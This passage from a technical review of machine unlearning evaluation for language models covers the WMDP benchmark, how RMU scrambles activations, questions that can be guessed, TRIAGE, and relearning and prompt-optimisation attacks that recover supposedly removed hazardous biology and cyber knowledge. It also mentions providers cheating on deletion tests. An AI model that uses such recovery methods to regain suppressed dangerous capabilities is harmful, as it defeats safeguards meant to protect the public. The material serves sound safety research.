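where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\theta_{\text{prev}}$ for the weights after the previous stage, and $\mu$ for a positive constant that keeps the new weights near the old ones. One model learns A and then B, and the other learns B and then A. Except in cases with probability zero, they end up with different weights.

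Both models then undergo gradient ascent on the same $k$ forget-set examples $(X_U, y_U)$, with step size $\eta$:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \frac{2\eta}{k}\, X_U^\top\left(X_U\theta_{t-1} - y_U\right).$$

Let $\Delta_t$ be the difference between the two models' weights after $t$ steps. If we subtract one model's update from the other's, $y_U$ cancels, which leaves

$$\Delta_t = (I + M)\,\Delta_{t-1}, \qquad M = \frac{2\eta}{k}\, X_U^\top X_U.$$

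After $t$ steps the difference is therefore $(I+M)^t\Delta_0$. In directions perpendicular to all the forget-set inputs, $M$ is zero and the difference does not change. In the directions those inputs span, $M$ has positive eigenvalues, and each step multiplies the difference along an eigenvector by $1 + \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. If $\lambda = 0.1$, a difference of 0.01 grows to about 1.2 after 50 steps and 138 after 100. With enough test inputs, the difference between the two models' predictions also grows exponentially.

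Suppose both models should match the same retrained model. If each model's predictions are within a distance $r$ of the retrained model's, the two models' predictions are within $2r$ of each other. So if they differ by more than $2r$, at least one model's predictions are more than $r$ from the retrained model's.

Comparing each training order with its own retrained model only delays the failure, because the two targets stay fixed while the edited models keep moving apart. A more serious objection is that too much gradient ascent ruins any model, so the theorem might apply only to runs that no developer would want. Yu and colleagues therefore tested whether the divergence appears early in language models.

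Yu and colleagues used five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They made four versions of each model by fine-tuning it on the same four datasets: general instructions, TOFU's invented authors, school maths problems from GSM8K, and refusals of unsafe requests. The first three datasets always came in the same order, while the refusals came first, second, third or last. The researchers then tried to remove the refusals with gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, a variant of NPO that makes no comparison with the original model. Without the refusal stage, all four versions have the same training sequence, so a single retrained model is a fair target for all of them.

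The versions diverged within a few steps, sometimes when they started with almost identical predictions. After one pass of gradient ascent over the refusals, the change in GSM8K accuracy differed by 24 percentage points between versions of the 13-billion-weight Llama model, and by 28 between versions of the largest Qwen model. Yu and colleagues used a smaller step size for these two models than for the others.

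The models also usually forgot the refusals most slowly when they had learned them last, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. The table shows how far the average log-probability of refusal phrases fell under gradient ascent, so higher numbers mean more forgetting.

| Refusal stage | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.9 | 14.9 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 0.1 |
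| Second | 5.3 | 7.2 | 0.3 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Third | 6.3 | 8.2 | 0.6 | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| Last | 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.9 |

In the largest Qwen model, refusals became more likely when the refusal stage had come last. Across all three methods, the version that learned the refusals last forgot them least in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. Results from benchmarks such as TOFU, in which researchers teach a model some facts and then immediately try to remove them, may therefore not carry over to data that a model learned several stages ago.

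In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a Llama model three responses to each of 40 unsafe requests, a refusal and two wordings of compliance, in all six possible orders. They then used gradient ascent to remove one of the compliant wordings. The other wording also became less likely than the refusal only in the two orders in which the model had learned the removed wording first.

None of these experiments included a retrained model, so although they show that the four versions can't all match one, they don't show which version comes closest. Yu and colleagues also exclude methods that use retain data, prepare for deletion during training or carry a certificate. Gradient difference and RMU both have a retain-set term, so the result doesn't cover them. It doesn't cover sharding either, in which a developer splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their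 predictions. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model that learned from it. Yu and colleagues expect methods that rely on retain data to need more of it as the training data become more varied, which would require much of the computation that retraining does.

### A game against a distinguisher

Forget quality and membership scores each check for one kind of difference from a retrained model. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a game modelled on cryptographers' definitions of secure encryption. An adversary picks a dataset, and a challenger trains a model on it and gives the model to the adversary. The adversary then picks a forget set. The challenger produces an unlearned model and a control (a new model trained without the forget set) and presents the two in random order, and the adversary has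 to say which is which.

The adversary knows the code for training and unlearning. In the white-box version of the game, the adversary also sees the weights of both models, while in the black-box version it can only send them inputs. An unlearning method passes if no efficient adversary can guess correctly with probability greater than one half plus a negligible amount. An amount is negligible if it shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every positive $c$ as a security parameter $n$ grows.

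Brimhall and colleagues played the game with image classifiers and four unlearning methods, for 128 rounds per setting. Their adversary used two scores. The first came from a membership inference attack, and most of the unlearned models scored as even less likely to have been trained on the deleted images than the controls did. The second measured how much each candidate's predictions on slightly noisy versions of the deleted images differed from the original model's. An unlearned model starts from the original weights, so its predictions tend to stay closer to the original's than those of a control, which starts from new random weights.

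The adversary won more than 60% of rounds at every size of forget set, and every round when the forget set was a whole class of images. One method came with an (ε, δ) certificate, but with 1,000 deleted images the adversary won every round against it at all five noise levels. This doesn't necessarily contradict the certificate. Brimhall and colleagues explain that the certificate limits how far unlearned models can be from retrained ones, but the unlearned models may still all lie on the side nearest the original model, which an adversary who has the original can use.

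They also proved that if training is random, no deterministic unlearning method can pass, because the adversary can run the unlearning code on the original model and see which candidate matches the result. By their account, this rules out three of the four methods they tested, including the one with a certificate, no matter how much developers improve the methods' scores.

This proof also shows that the game tests for more than removal. Suppose a company's unlearning code retrains from scratch on the retain set, always with the same published random seed (the number that fixes all the random choices). The new model contains nothing from the forget set, but the adversary can run the same code, recognise the result and win. The game is also too strict when training on the forget set had no effect. Triantafillou and colleagues would leave the model unchanged in that case, and an adversary who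 holds the original would recognise it. An adversary who wins has shown that the unlearned model differs from a new, independent training run, but may have learned nothing about the deleted data.

Adding noise to the model's answers can, alone, hide the difference from the control only by making those answers useless. The adversary may choose the entire dataset as the forget set, which makes the control an untrained model, and the original model's answers would then have to be as useless as the control's. Brimhall and colleagues restrict this result to noise in the answers and leave open whether noise during training could work.

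They suggest that a weaker version of the game could allow the adversary a limited advantage or withhold the original model. Withholding the model is reasonable if the company never released it, but not if it published the weights, since anyone could have kept a copy.

### Checks without a full retraining

Developers who can't afford to retrain can test their method on a small problem where they can. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) designed a very simple one in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*. A model learns every combination of several colours and shapes, each from one example. If the developer deletes the red circle, the model should give it little probability and still treat all the other combinations as equally likely. Of the 20 approaches they compared, only retraining from scratch worked for every combination.

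A method that fails on such a simple task probably shouldn't be trusted on a large model. Success on a small model is weaker evidence, and given Yu and colleagues' results, a developer should at least train the small model in the same stages and order as the large one.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a membership inference attack can detect real deletions. They trained 502 models, deleting single examples by retraining without them, and the attack missed many of the deletions. For 7.8% of the examples, they could detect the deletion only by examining more of the model's internal activations. So when an attack finds no change, the unlearning may have failed, or it may have worked without the attack detecting it.

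Other researchers try to do without the retrained model. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) proposes estimating how close the edited model is to a retrained one. The method compares the edited model with the original on the forget set, then corrects for the shift that fine-tuning on the retain set causes, measured on data that neither model has seen. The estimate depends on the shift being similar for the forget set. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) instead tests for statistical dependence that would reveal that the forget set still influences the model.

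Planted data remove the need for a reference model, because we know in advance what a retrained model would do. Someone who might later ask for deletion could put a small coloured patch on their photographs and label them all "ship". A model trained on them learns to answer "ship" whenever it sees the patch. After the deletion, the person sends the model 20 new pictures with the patch. With ten equally common classes, a model that never saw the planted photographs should answer "ship" about twice. If the tested model answers "ship" 15 times, the planted photographs still influence it. The random birth years that Deeb and Roger used work the same way, because a model that never saw them can only guess.

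Such a test has to start before training, and it checks only the planted examples. These are unusual by design, so the model may memorise them more strongly than ordinary data. Sarmasarkar and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Zhang and others showing that a dishonest provider can cheat on such tests. For example, a provider who noticed the patch could train the model to ignore it while keeping everything else the model had learned from the photographs.

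The remaining option is to audit the procedure, as Thudi and colleagues recommend. Suliman and colleagues could recompute training steps with no error on the same hardware and with deterministic settings, so under those conditions any discrepancy would reveal a forged step. *zkUnlearner* (2025) presents a system for cases where the verifier may not see the data. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, and includes defences against two known ways of finding substitute batches.

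Thudi and colleagues warn that proof of a correct calculation isn't enough, because a developer can perform a correct calculation on forged batches. They think an audit would also need to control where the data come from. It would probably help if someone else chose the random seed that determines the batches, since the developer could no longer search for convenient batches. The value of an audit also depends on the procedure it verifies. Proof that a hospital had retrained its model without a patient's X-ray would be strong evidence of deletion, but proof that it had run gradient ascent on the X-ray would not be.

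## The case for near-random accuracy on the forget set, and how suppression achieves it

A developer who can't retrain a model and won't open its procedures to an audit can still let outsiders ask the model questions. If the model's accuracy on four-option questions about dangerous biology has fallen from 64% to about 25%, it does no better than random guessing. Outsiders can check this without a second model, the training data or the weights.

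The test also suits abilities that aren't defined by a list of documents. Retraining a model without its knowledge of bomb-making requires finding every document that taught it. An evaluator who writes exam questions can skip that step, because the questions describe the ability directly. A model that has lost its dangerous knowledge shouldn't do well on questions about it, wherever it learned the answers. Chance would be the wrong target for a set of deleted photographs, though, because a retrained classifier might still get 92% of them right.

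The test also measures something close to what most users encounter. Li and colleagues point out that people who reach a model over the internet see only its outputs, not its activations. Ren and colleagues argue that data protection law may require real removal, while a developer filtering out harmful knowledge may only need to keep it out of the outputs. If the weights stay on the company's servers and no prompt can recover the knowledge, a suppressed fact is about as harmless as a deleted one.

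### WMDP and the 25% target

WMDP cost more than $200,000 to develop. It has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Unlearning methods don't train on these questions. Li and colleagues used research papers and documents from the code-sharing site GitHub as the forget set, so a method has to generalise from those texts to the questions.

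*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) puts the criterion plainly: accuracy close to 0.25 indicates successful unlearning. A model that printed random letters would meet it, so evaluators also require general abilities to hold steady. They usually check this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from history to computer science, and MT-Bench, which rates conversation. Li and colleagues compared four methods on Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights:

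| | Original model | RMU | SSD | SCRUB | LLMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7% | 31.2% | 50.2% | 43.8% | 59.5% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% | 35.0% | 39.3% | 39.5% |
| MMLU | 58.1% | 57.1% | 40.7% | 51.2% | 44.7% |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 7.10 | 5.48 | 1.43 | 1.00 |

Only RMU came near 25% accuracy without badly damaging the model. Random guessing would get about 318 of the 1,273 questions right, and chance rarely shifts that number by more than 30. RMU's 31.2% is about 397 correct answers, well outside that range. Some knowledge may have survived, or some of the questions may be easy to guess, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

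### How RMU scrambles activations

RMU's forget loss is the squared distance between the edited model's activations on hazardous text and a target vector $c\,u$, averaged over tokens at one chosen layer. Li and colleagues create the random direction $u$ by drawing each coordinate at random between 0 and 1 and scaling the vector to length 1. They keep $u$ fixed throughout training, and the constant $c$ sets the target's length. The loss reaches zero when every token of every hazardous text produces $c\,u$, so minimising it erases the differences between hazardous sentences. Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that later layers also have trouble processing unusually long activation vectors.

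The retain loss penalises any change in the activations on harmless text. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing texts for this purpose, but RMU worked better with Wikipedia, because training on texts so close to the forget set tended to restore the hazardous knowledge. With Wikipedia, however, the method had no way to separate dangerous virology from ordinary virology, and the edited model did much worse on MMLU's questions about virology and computer security.

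RMU updates the weights of only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it. All later layers keep their original weights, so any facts stored there remain, but on hazardous text those layers no longer receive the input that would bring the facts out. Li and colleagues concede that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". In its defence, they trained linear probes on the edited model's activations to predict the right answers, and at every layer the probes did only slightly better than chance. Because the probes tested the activations after scrambling, this result is only weak evidence about what the weights still store.

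If RMU works by flooding the later layers, the direction shouldn't matter much. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, tested this with a variant whose target is the original activation plus $c\,u$. (Here too $u$ has to stay fixed. If it were redrawn at random at each step, the targets would average out to the original activation, and training would not push the model away from it.) With a random $u$, Zephyr's WMDP accuracy fell from 54.4% to 25.6%. They then replaced $u$ with a direction that separates true statements from false ones, and accuracy fell to 28.2%. But this second model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 39.0% to 44.9% on questions with one right answer. With a direction from negative to positive sentiment, WMDP accuracy fell to 26.5%, and the model recognised only 43.9% of negative film reviews as negative, down from 82.5%.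 A developer who looked only at WMDP would miss these differences between the three edits.

### Other routes to a low score

If the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, a model that always answers A scores 25%, whatever knowledge it contains. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, applied RMU to a small Gemma model from Google. The edited model answered A on 62% of the biology questions, up from 25% before the edit. This is roughly what we would expect if hazardous questions all produce similar inputs to the later layers.

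Reordering the options shows whether a model always picks the same letter. Four options have 24 possible orders, and a model that always answers A is right in the six that put the right option first. A model that guesses at random is also right in about six, but in no particular pattern. A model that picks the same wrong answer wherever it appears is never right. Farrell and colleagues used the same idea to decide which of their original model's correct answers reflected real knowledge. The model answered 560 of the 1,273 biology questions correctly in the standard order, but only 172 in all 24 orders.

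A model can also come to prefer a wrong answer. Farrell and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at a time. One feature responded to text about natural selection and mutation. On a question about antibiotic resistance in captive bats, the model gave the right option, A, more than 99% probability. Setting the feature to zero whenever it was active changed nothing. As they set it to increasingly negative values, probability shifted from A to C, which received more than 99% at around −20. They hadn't changed the weights, so the model would give the right answer again once the intervention stopped. Fine-tuning on deliberately wrong answers is meant to produce much the same result by changing the weights, and Ren and colleagues class it as suppression.

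Some edited models usually decline to answer when given the option. The standard test hides this because it compares only the probabilities of A, B, C and D. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to the biology questions. The original model chose it 12.4% of the time, a model edited with RMU 62.5%, and a model edited with negative preference optimization (NPO) 94.2%. The NPO model's written answers were often gibberish, or had placeholder symbols where the sensitive words should be, so it may have chosen the fifth option only because it had learned to avoid everything connected with the other four, not because it didn't know the answer.

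The crudest way to reach near-random accuracy is to break the model. A model that can no longer read a question or follow the format will score about 25% on every subject. The check on general abilities is good at detecting this damage, and a developer who skips it may mistake a broken model for a safe one.

### Scores below chance

*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) treats a lower WMDP score as a stronger unlearning effect, even below the 25% expected from random guessing. By that standard, a model that gets every question wrong is better than one that guesses.

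Suppose an edited model gets 100 of 1,000 four-option questions right. Blind guessing would get about 250, give or take 30. For the model to score this far below chance, its choices must depend in some way on which option is right, and an attacker can exploit that. If the attacker rules out the model's choice and guesses among the other three, the score rises to about 30%. If a model always gave the right option the lowest probability, an attacker could score 100% by picking the lowest-ranked option each time.

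The dependence doesn't have to come from knowledge of biology. Suppose the longest option is right in 40% of the questions on a four-option test. A model that avoided the longest option and chose evenly among the other three would be right 20% of the time without knowing anything. So a score below chance is only a reason to look for hidden knowledge, and reordering or rewording the options is an easy way to start.

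### Questions that a model can guess

If the longest option is right 40% of the time, someone who always picks it will score 40% without reading a single question.

Other cues are subtler. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a question whose options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model that sees only the options might choose the soda can because it is the only drink. It might also infer that the question is about recycling, because the other three don't degrade, and choose the can for that reason. The first choice exploits a flaw in the question, but the second uses real knowledge, so a correct answer without the question isn't always a lucky guess.

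*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that three models all correctly answered 405 of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions (31.8%) from the options alone. A model with no knowledge of hazardous biology that used the cues in the options equally well would get those 405 right and, by guessing, a quarter of the remaining 868, for a score of 49%. This estimate is probably too high, since the three models may have used some biology to infer the question. Still, it suggests that a model with a good grasp of language but no hazardous knowledge should score well above 25%. An edited model that scores 26% may also have lost the ability to make sensible guesses, which would point to scrambling.

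Some cybersecurity questions can also be guessed from their wording. One WMDP question asks about the purpose of the "-max_len" flag in LibFuzzer, a software testing tool, and the answer is that it sets the maximum length of a test input. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) lists this among the questions on which an attack most easily raised an unlearned model's accuracy. The right answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions where the attack helped, and in one of the seven where it didn't. These samples are small, but some of the accuracy regained after an attack may come from skill at guessing.

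Other questions in the benchmark aren't dangerous. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), researchers read a sample of 128 cybersecurity questions and judged 20 to be harmless. Their model, Gemma 2 9B, originally scored 58%. If a perfect edit reduced it to guessing on the 108 dangerous questions and left it at 58% on the others, it would score

$$\frac{108 \times 0.25 + 20 \times 0.58}{128} \approx 0.30.$$

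If the original model knew all 20 harmless answers, the figure would be 37%, so a model that scores 25% on the full set has probably lost some knowledge it should have kept.

Evaluators can drop the guessable questions, as *Deep Ignorance* does to get its subset of 868. They can also replace the 25% baseline with the score of a similar model that never learned the material. That baseline is better, but somebody has to train the model, and one of the test's main attractions is that it doesn't otherwise require this.

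### Answers in the model's own words

An attacker who wants help with a weapon will ask open-ended questions rather than multiple-choice ones. In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore also had twelve kinds of edited model write answers to the WMDP biology questions. They scored how far each answer agreed with what the original model would have said.

Models edited with RMU and NPO could have the same multiple-choice accuracy but quite different scores for written answers. In one example, both models picked the same wrong option, which counts as a success, and both wrote nonsense when they had to answer in writing. Multiple-choice tests of general knowledge also didn't show how differently the two methods affected general abilities. NPO did about as well as RMU on them but much worse at solving maths problems and following instructions.

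For models trained to refuse, multiple choice gives the opposite error. It forces them to name a letter, so their accuracy stays high and the method looks weak. One such method, direct preference optimization (DPO), here trains the model to prefer a refusal over the forget-set answer. It looked considerably better when tested on written answers, and kept nearly all of the original model's skill at maths and following instructions.

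However, written answers don't show whether the knowledge is gone. A refusal, gibberish and an honest "I don't know" all earn a good forget score because they differ from the original answer, so a model can score well by evading the question.

Even the method of scoring multiple-choice answers can change whether knowledge appears to have been removed. An evaluator can take the letter with the highest probability, or compare the average log-probability of the words in each option. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that after a fine-tuning attack, an unlearned model recovered the original accuracy by the first measure but not by the second.

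A test made only from the forget set can also miss deleted facts that can be deduced from what the model retains. Suppose a model learned that Aidan Li was born in 1965 and that his sister, born in 1970, is five years younger. After unlearning, it may guess at random when asked for Aidan's birth year but still correctly give his sister's birth year and the age gap. The model would pass the test, although anyone could calculate Aidan's birth year from those two answers.

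### TRIAGE

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, looked at what edits with similar scores had done inside the model. (This is Peter Triantafillou, not Eleni Triantafillou, who led the work on untraining and unlearning.) They tested 12 methods on four models with 3 to 32 billion weights, using WMDP, TOFU and MUSE. To save compute, they didn't run the largest model on TOFU or the news half of MUSE.

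Their main measure, CoFi, asks how sensitive the model's predictions on a set of texts are to each weight. For weight $i$ they take the derivative of the loss, square it and average over the texts:

$$F_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2.$$

The CoFi shift compares the list $F$ before and after unlearning. It is the length of the difference between the two lists, as a percentage of the length of the first. A second measure, CHess, does the same with second derivatives, which describe how sharply the loss curves. Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge that neither measures whether the knowledge is gone.

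They calculate the shift on three sets of texts. For WMDP these are the hazardous texts, harmless texts from neighbouring fields such as general biology and programming, and Wikipedia. The pattern puts each edited model in one of four classes:

- No-op: the shift is below 1.5% on all three sets.
- Globally destructive: the shift on Wikipedia is at least three quarters of the larger of the other two shifts, and above 1%.
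- Partially localized: the shift is larger on the hazardous texts than on the neighbouring ones.
- Collateral dominant: the shift on the neighbouring texts is at least as large as on the hazardous ones.

The table gives accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP. The last column shows how many percentage points each model regained in a relearning attack, averaged over biology and cybersecurity. ATU was a no-op here, so it stands in for the original model, whose WMDP scores were almost identical.

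| Method | Class | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | Virology | Computer security | Other MMLU subjects | Regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | No-op | 69.8 | 44.1 | 53 | 82 | 65.7 | 0.3 |
| RMU | Partially localized | 32.9 | 25.9 | 49 | 58 | 64.7 | 27.4 |
| Adaptive-RMU | Collateral dominant | 26.9 | 25.6 | 31 | 32 | 61.4 | 30.2 |
| NPO | Collateral dominant | 52.9 | 27.6 | 54 | 58 | 62.9 | 15.9 |
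| DPO | Collateral dominant | 64.1 | 39.3 | 53 | 70 | 64.1 | 5.9 |
| LoKU+FILA | Globally destructive | 23.4 | 23.5 | 32 | 29 | 25.3 | 1.2 |
| Gradient ascent | Globally destructive | 24.7 | 26.6 | 28 | 28 | 26.8 | 0.0 |

Models treated with RMU, Adaptive-RMU and gradient ascent all score about 26% on cybersecurity. RMU had little effect on most other subjects. Adaptive-RMU, a variant that adjusts the length of the target vector, also reduced accuracy on ordinary computer security from 82% to 32%. Gradient ascent reduced the model to guessing on every subject.

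An average over all of MMLU would mostly hide the drop in the computer security score caused by Adaptive-RMU, and even scores on neighbouring subjects understate some of the damage from unlearning. The NPO model answered multiple-choice virology questions as well as before, but it had become much worse at predicting ordinary biology texts. Its perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability, rose about $10^{30}$-fold on harmless neighbouring texts, almost as much as on the hazardous ones, and hardly changed on Wikipedia.

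What CoFi adds is less clear. DPO caused the largest shift on neighbouring texts, 17.8%, but lowered accuracy on neighbouring subjects by only 6.6% of its original value. Across the 12 methods, Ataee and Triantafillou found essentially no correlation between the two measures of how far an edit was confined to its target. They suggest that CoFi may be detecting damage that the exams don't, or internal changes with no consequences. Perplexity supports the first explanation for NPO and DPO, but they can't check CoFi directly because nobody knows where in the weights the knowledge is stored.

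The same method can also fall into different classes. RMU was a no-op on Qwen3-32B, the largest model, partially localized on both Llama models and collateral dominant on Zephyr. Almost none of the methods lowered Qwen's WMDP scores, probably because the settings were too weak for a model of that size. Most edits were also no-ops on TOFU and MUSE's news articles, but that result is ambiguous because removing the traces of a short fine-tuning run may need only a tiny change. On MUSE's books, NPO moved the forget set by 13.3% and the neighbouring text by 0.03%, although those sets contain only a handful of documents.

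For the relearning attack, Ataee and Triantafillou fine-tuned 11 of the edited Llama models on 50 documents from the forget set for five passes. RMU's biology score rose from 32.9% to 69.4% and its cybersecurity score from 25.9% to 44.1%, which is almost exactly where the original model had been. The trial had no control model that had never learned the material, but the same fine-tuning raised the no-op models' scores by less than one point. The documents therefore probably taught little new, and most of what RMU regained must already have been in its weights.

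They also report that models with larger CoFi shifts on the forget set regained more accuracy. This may be less informative than it sounds, because RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, DPO and SimNPO all ended up close to the original scores. The amount each regained therefore mostly reflects how much it had lost.

Gradient ascent left forget-set accuracy at 25% both before and after the attack, so an evaluator who looked only at those scores would rank it as the best method in the trial. But after the attack the collapsed model still scored only 29% on the other MMLU subjects, so its failure on hazardous biology is not evidence of what it had forgotten. Gradient ascent also made Zephyr collapse in the same way, with every score close to 25%, yet the 50 documents raised its accuracy on hazardous knowledge by 16.5 points.

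## The case for resistance to elicitation: the knowledge should stay gone when someone tries to recover it

A company that runs a model on its own servers can repair an edit that turns out to be shallow. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, and Sondej, Yang and Mahdi point out in *RepSelect* (2026) that nobody can patch those copies afterwards. Companies that let customers fine-tune a model through an online service take a similar risk, even if they keep the weights private.

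When the worry is misuse, the model's score after the most successful attack matters much more than its average score across attacks. Suppose an evaluator tries 100 ways of recovering deleted knowledge, and 99 leave the model at 26% on four-option questions while one raises it to 62%. Attackers will use the one that works and tell each other about it.

### Zero information about the answer

Deeb and Roger define removal by asking what would have happened if the fact had been different. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949, the training text would give that year instead, and training would produce slightly different weights. An edit has removed the fact if the edited weights would be the same in either case, apart from the ordinary randomness of training.

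Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights, which depend on $Y$, and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Then $U$ removes the answer completely if and only if

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is Shannon's mutual information. If the condition holds, the data-processing inequality guarantees that no attack that starts from the weights alone can beat guessing, however much computing power it uses. A model retrained without the fact meets the condition even if it happens to favour 1948. A model that has learned to avoid the right answer fails, since the avoidance gives the answer away.

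The definition only suits facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. For example, general knowledge tells us that the World Health Organization wasn't founded a million years ago, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 1948 and 1949 as the founding year.

Requiring low mutual information is also stricter than a defender may need. If an edit could encrypt the fact inside the weights and discard the key, the mutual information would stay high, but no real attacker could read the fact. Deeb and Roger accept that safety might only require making information hard enough to reach, but they still prefer to aim for removal because evaluators tend to overestimate how well a model resists jailbreaks.

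Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, which has billions of weights and only one history. Deeb and Roger replace it with a contest. The developer lists the facts to remove, splits them at random into two parts, $T$ and $V$, and unlearns both. The attacker gets the edited weights and the facts in $T$, and tries to recover the facts in $V$. The best unlearning method is

$$U^* = \arg\min_U\; \max_{\text{Attack}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(V,T)}\left[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\right].$$

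The expectation averages over ways of splitting the facts. The attacker picks the attack that gives the highest average accuracy on $V$, and the developer picks the method that keeps this maximum as low as possible.

High accuracy on $V$ proves that information remains, and Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives the minimum amount. If four answers are equally likely and the attacker is wrong a fraction $e$ of the time, the weights hold at least

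$$2 - h(e) - e\log_2 3$$

bits per question, where $h(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$. This assumes that $T$ doesn't help anyone guess $V$. At 62% accuracy the minimum is 0.44 bits, out of the two bits it takes to name one of four options. At 25% the minimum is zero, which is compatible with any amount of hidden information. At 10%, well below chance, it rises again to 0.10 bits.

### Uncovered or taught afresh

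If an attacker fine-tunes the edited model on sentences about Aidan Li and it then gives his birth year, the year may have been in the weights all along, or the attacker may have put it there. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) makes the same distinction between eliciting an ability and teaching one. A model with a hidden ability and a model without it can look identical before fine-tuning, and both can become more accurate as they see more data, so the learning curve alone doesn't show whether the ability was already there. The distinction matters in practice because someone with few resources can elicit a hidden ability, while teaching a missing one takes more information.

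Elicitation gives a clear answer when very little fine-tuning restores most of the lost accuracy. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* cites a 2024 experiment by Łucki and colleagues on a model edited with RMU, which scored 29.9% on WMDP's biology questions. After fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set, it scored 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five harmless examples can't contain the answers to the roughly 410 additional questions on hazardous biology that the model got right, so most of that knowledge must have survived the edit.

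Most cases are less clear, because fine-tuning can teach more than it appears to. The same paper reports a test on Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed. Fine-tuning it on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors significantly improved its accuracy on questions about others. Phi-1.5 had not been trained on anything about those other authors, so the improvement can't have been recovered knowledge. The model probably learned patterns that the questions share, such as what a right answer tends to look like. An evaluator who ran this test on an unlearned model might have mistaken the improvement for a sign that the knowledge was still there.

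Even a prompt can carry information into a model. Łucki and colleagues used automatically optimised prompts of 100 tokens, which raised an edited model's accuracy to nearly 55%. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a prompt can hold roughly 1,500 bits, and naming the right option for 55% of 1,300 questions takes about 1,430. The prompt therefore had room for the answers, though this doesn't show that it contained them. The optimisation used fewer than ten questions, so any other answers would have had to come from elsewhere, possibly from the original model, which the optimisation also used for comparison. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* recommends that evaluators measure how much information an attack brings in and give attackers a fixed "injection budget".

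### The independent-facts test

Deeb and Roger avoid the problem by choosing facts so that those in $T$ reveal nothing about those in $V$. The attacker can then fine-tune on $T$ for as long as necessary without teaching the model any answers in $V$. Fine-tuning on $T$ does train the model to output such facts again. Since the same edit suppressed both parts, this effect should carry over to $V$ if the facts are still in the model.

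Earlier relearning tests lacked this protection. Evaluators fine-tuned the model on part of the forget set and counted the steps until the ability returned, but they couldn't tell how many steps would show that the ability had been removed rather than hidden. They also had to keep the fine-tuning small, in case the examples leaked answers to the test questions.

Deeb and Roger used four collections of facts:

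- Years: major events of the twentieth century and when they happened, such as the release of Pac-Man in 1980.
- MMLU: exam questions in ten groups of subjects with little overlap. The attacker trains on four groups and is tested on a fifth, while the other five serve as the retain set.
- WMDP-Deduped: 785 of the 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. The full set has many near-duplicates, so practice on one question would teach the answer to another.
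- Random Birthdays: the invented people and random birth years that include Aidan Li.

In each test the attacker was given 628 facts and had to answer questions about 157 others. The edits used ordinary sentences, while the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions, because unlearning should remove a fact and not just one phrasing of it.

As a control, Deeb and Roger also ran the attack on a model that had never learned any of the birthdays. Its best score on the held-out people was 31.2%. That is higher than 25%, but they kept the best of several noisy scores from different training settings, which raises the result.

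An attack that recovers nothing is evidence of removal only if it would have recovered facts that were merely hidden. To test their attack, Deeb and Roger built a model in which the facts were certain to be hidden. They first taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. Then they froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, although the first half still contained everything it had learned. Retraining on $T$ raised that accuracy to 83%.

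Fine-tuning can also repair a broken model, so a relearning test should measure general ability too. In the relearning attack from *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, a Zephyr model that gradient ascent had ruined improved from 26.3% to 54.5% on general subjects. Its gain on hazardous questions may therefore come mostly from regaining the ability to answer questions at all.

### At least 88% recovered

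Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, RMU and fine-tuning on wrong answers. They set the strength of each edit so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. RMU and gradient difference lowered accuracy on the forget set considerably, and training on wrong answers lowered it less.

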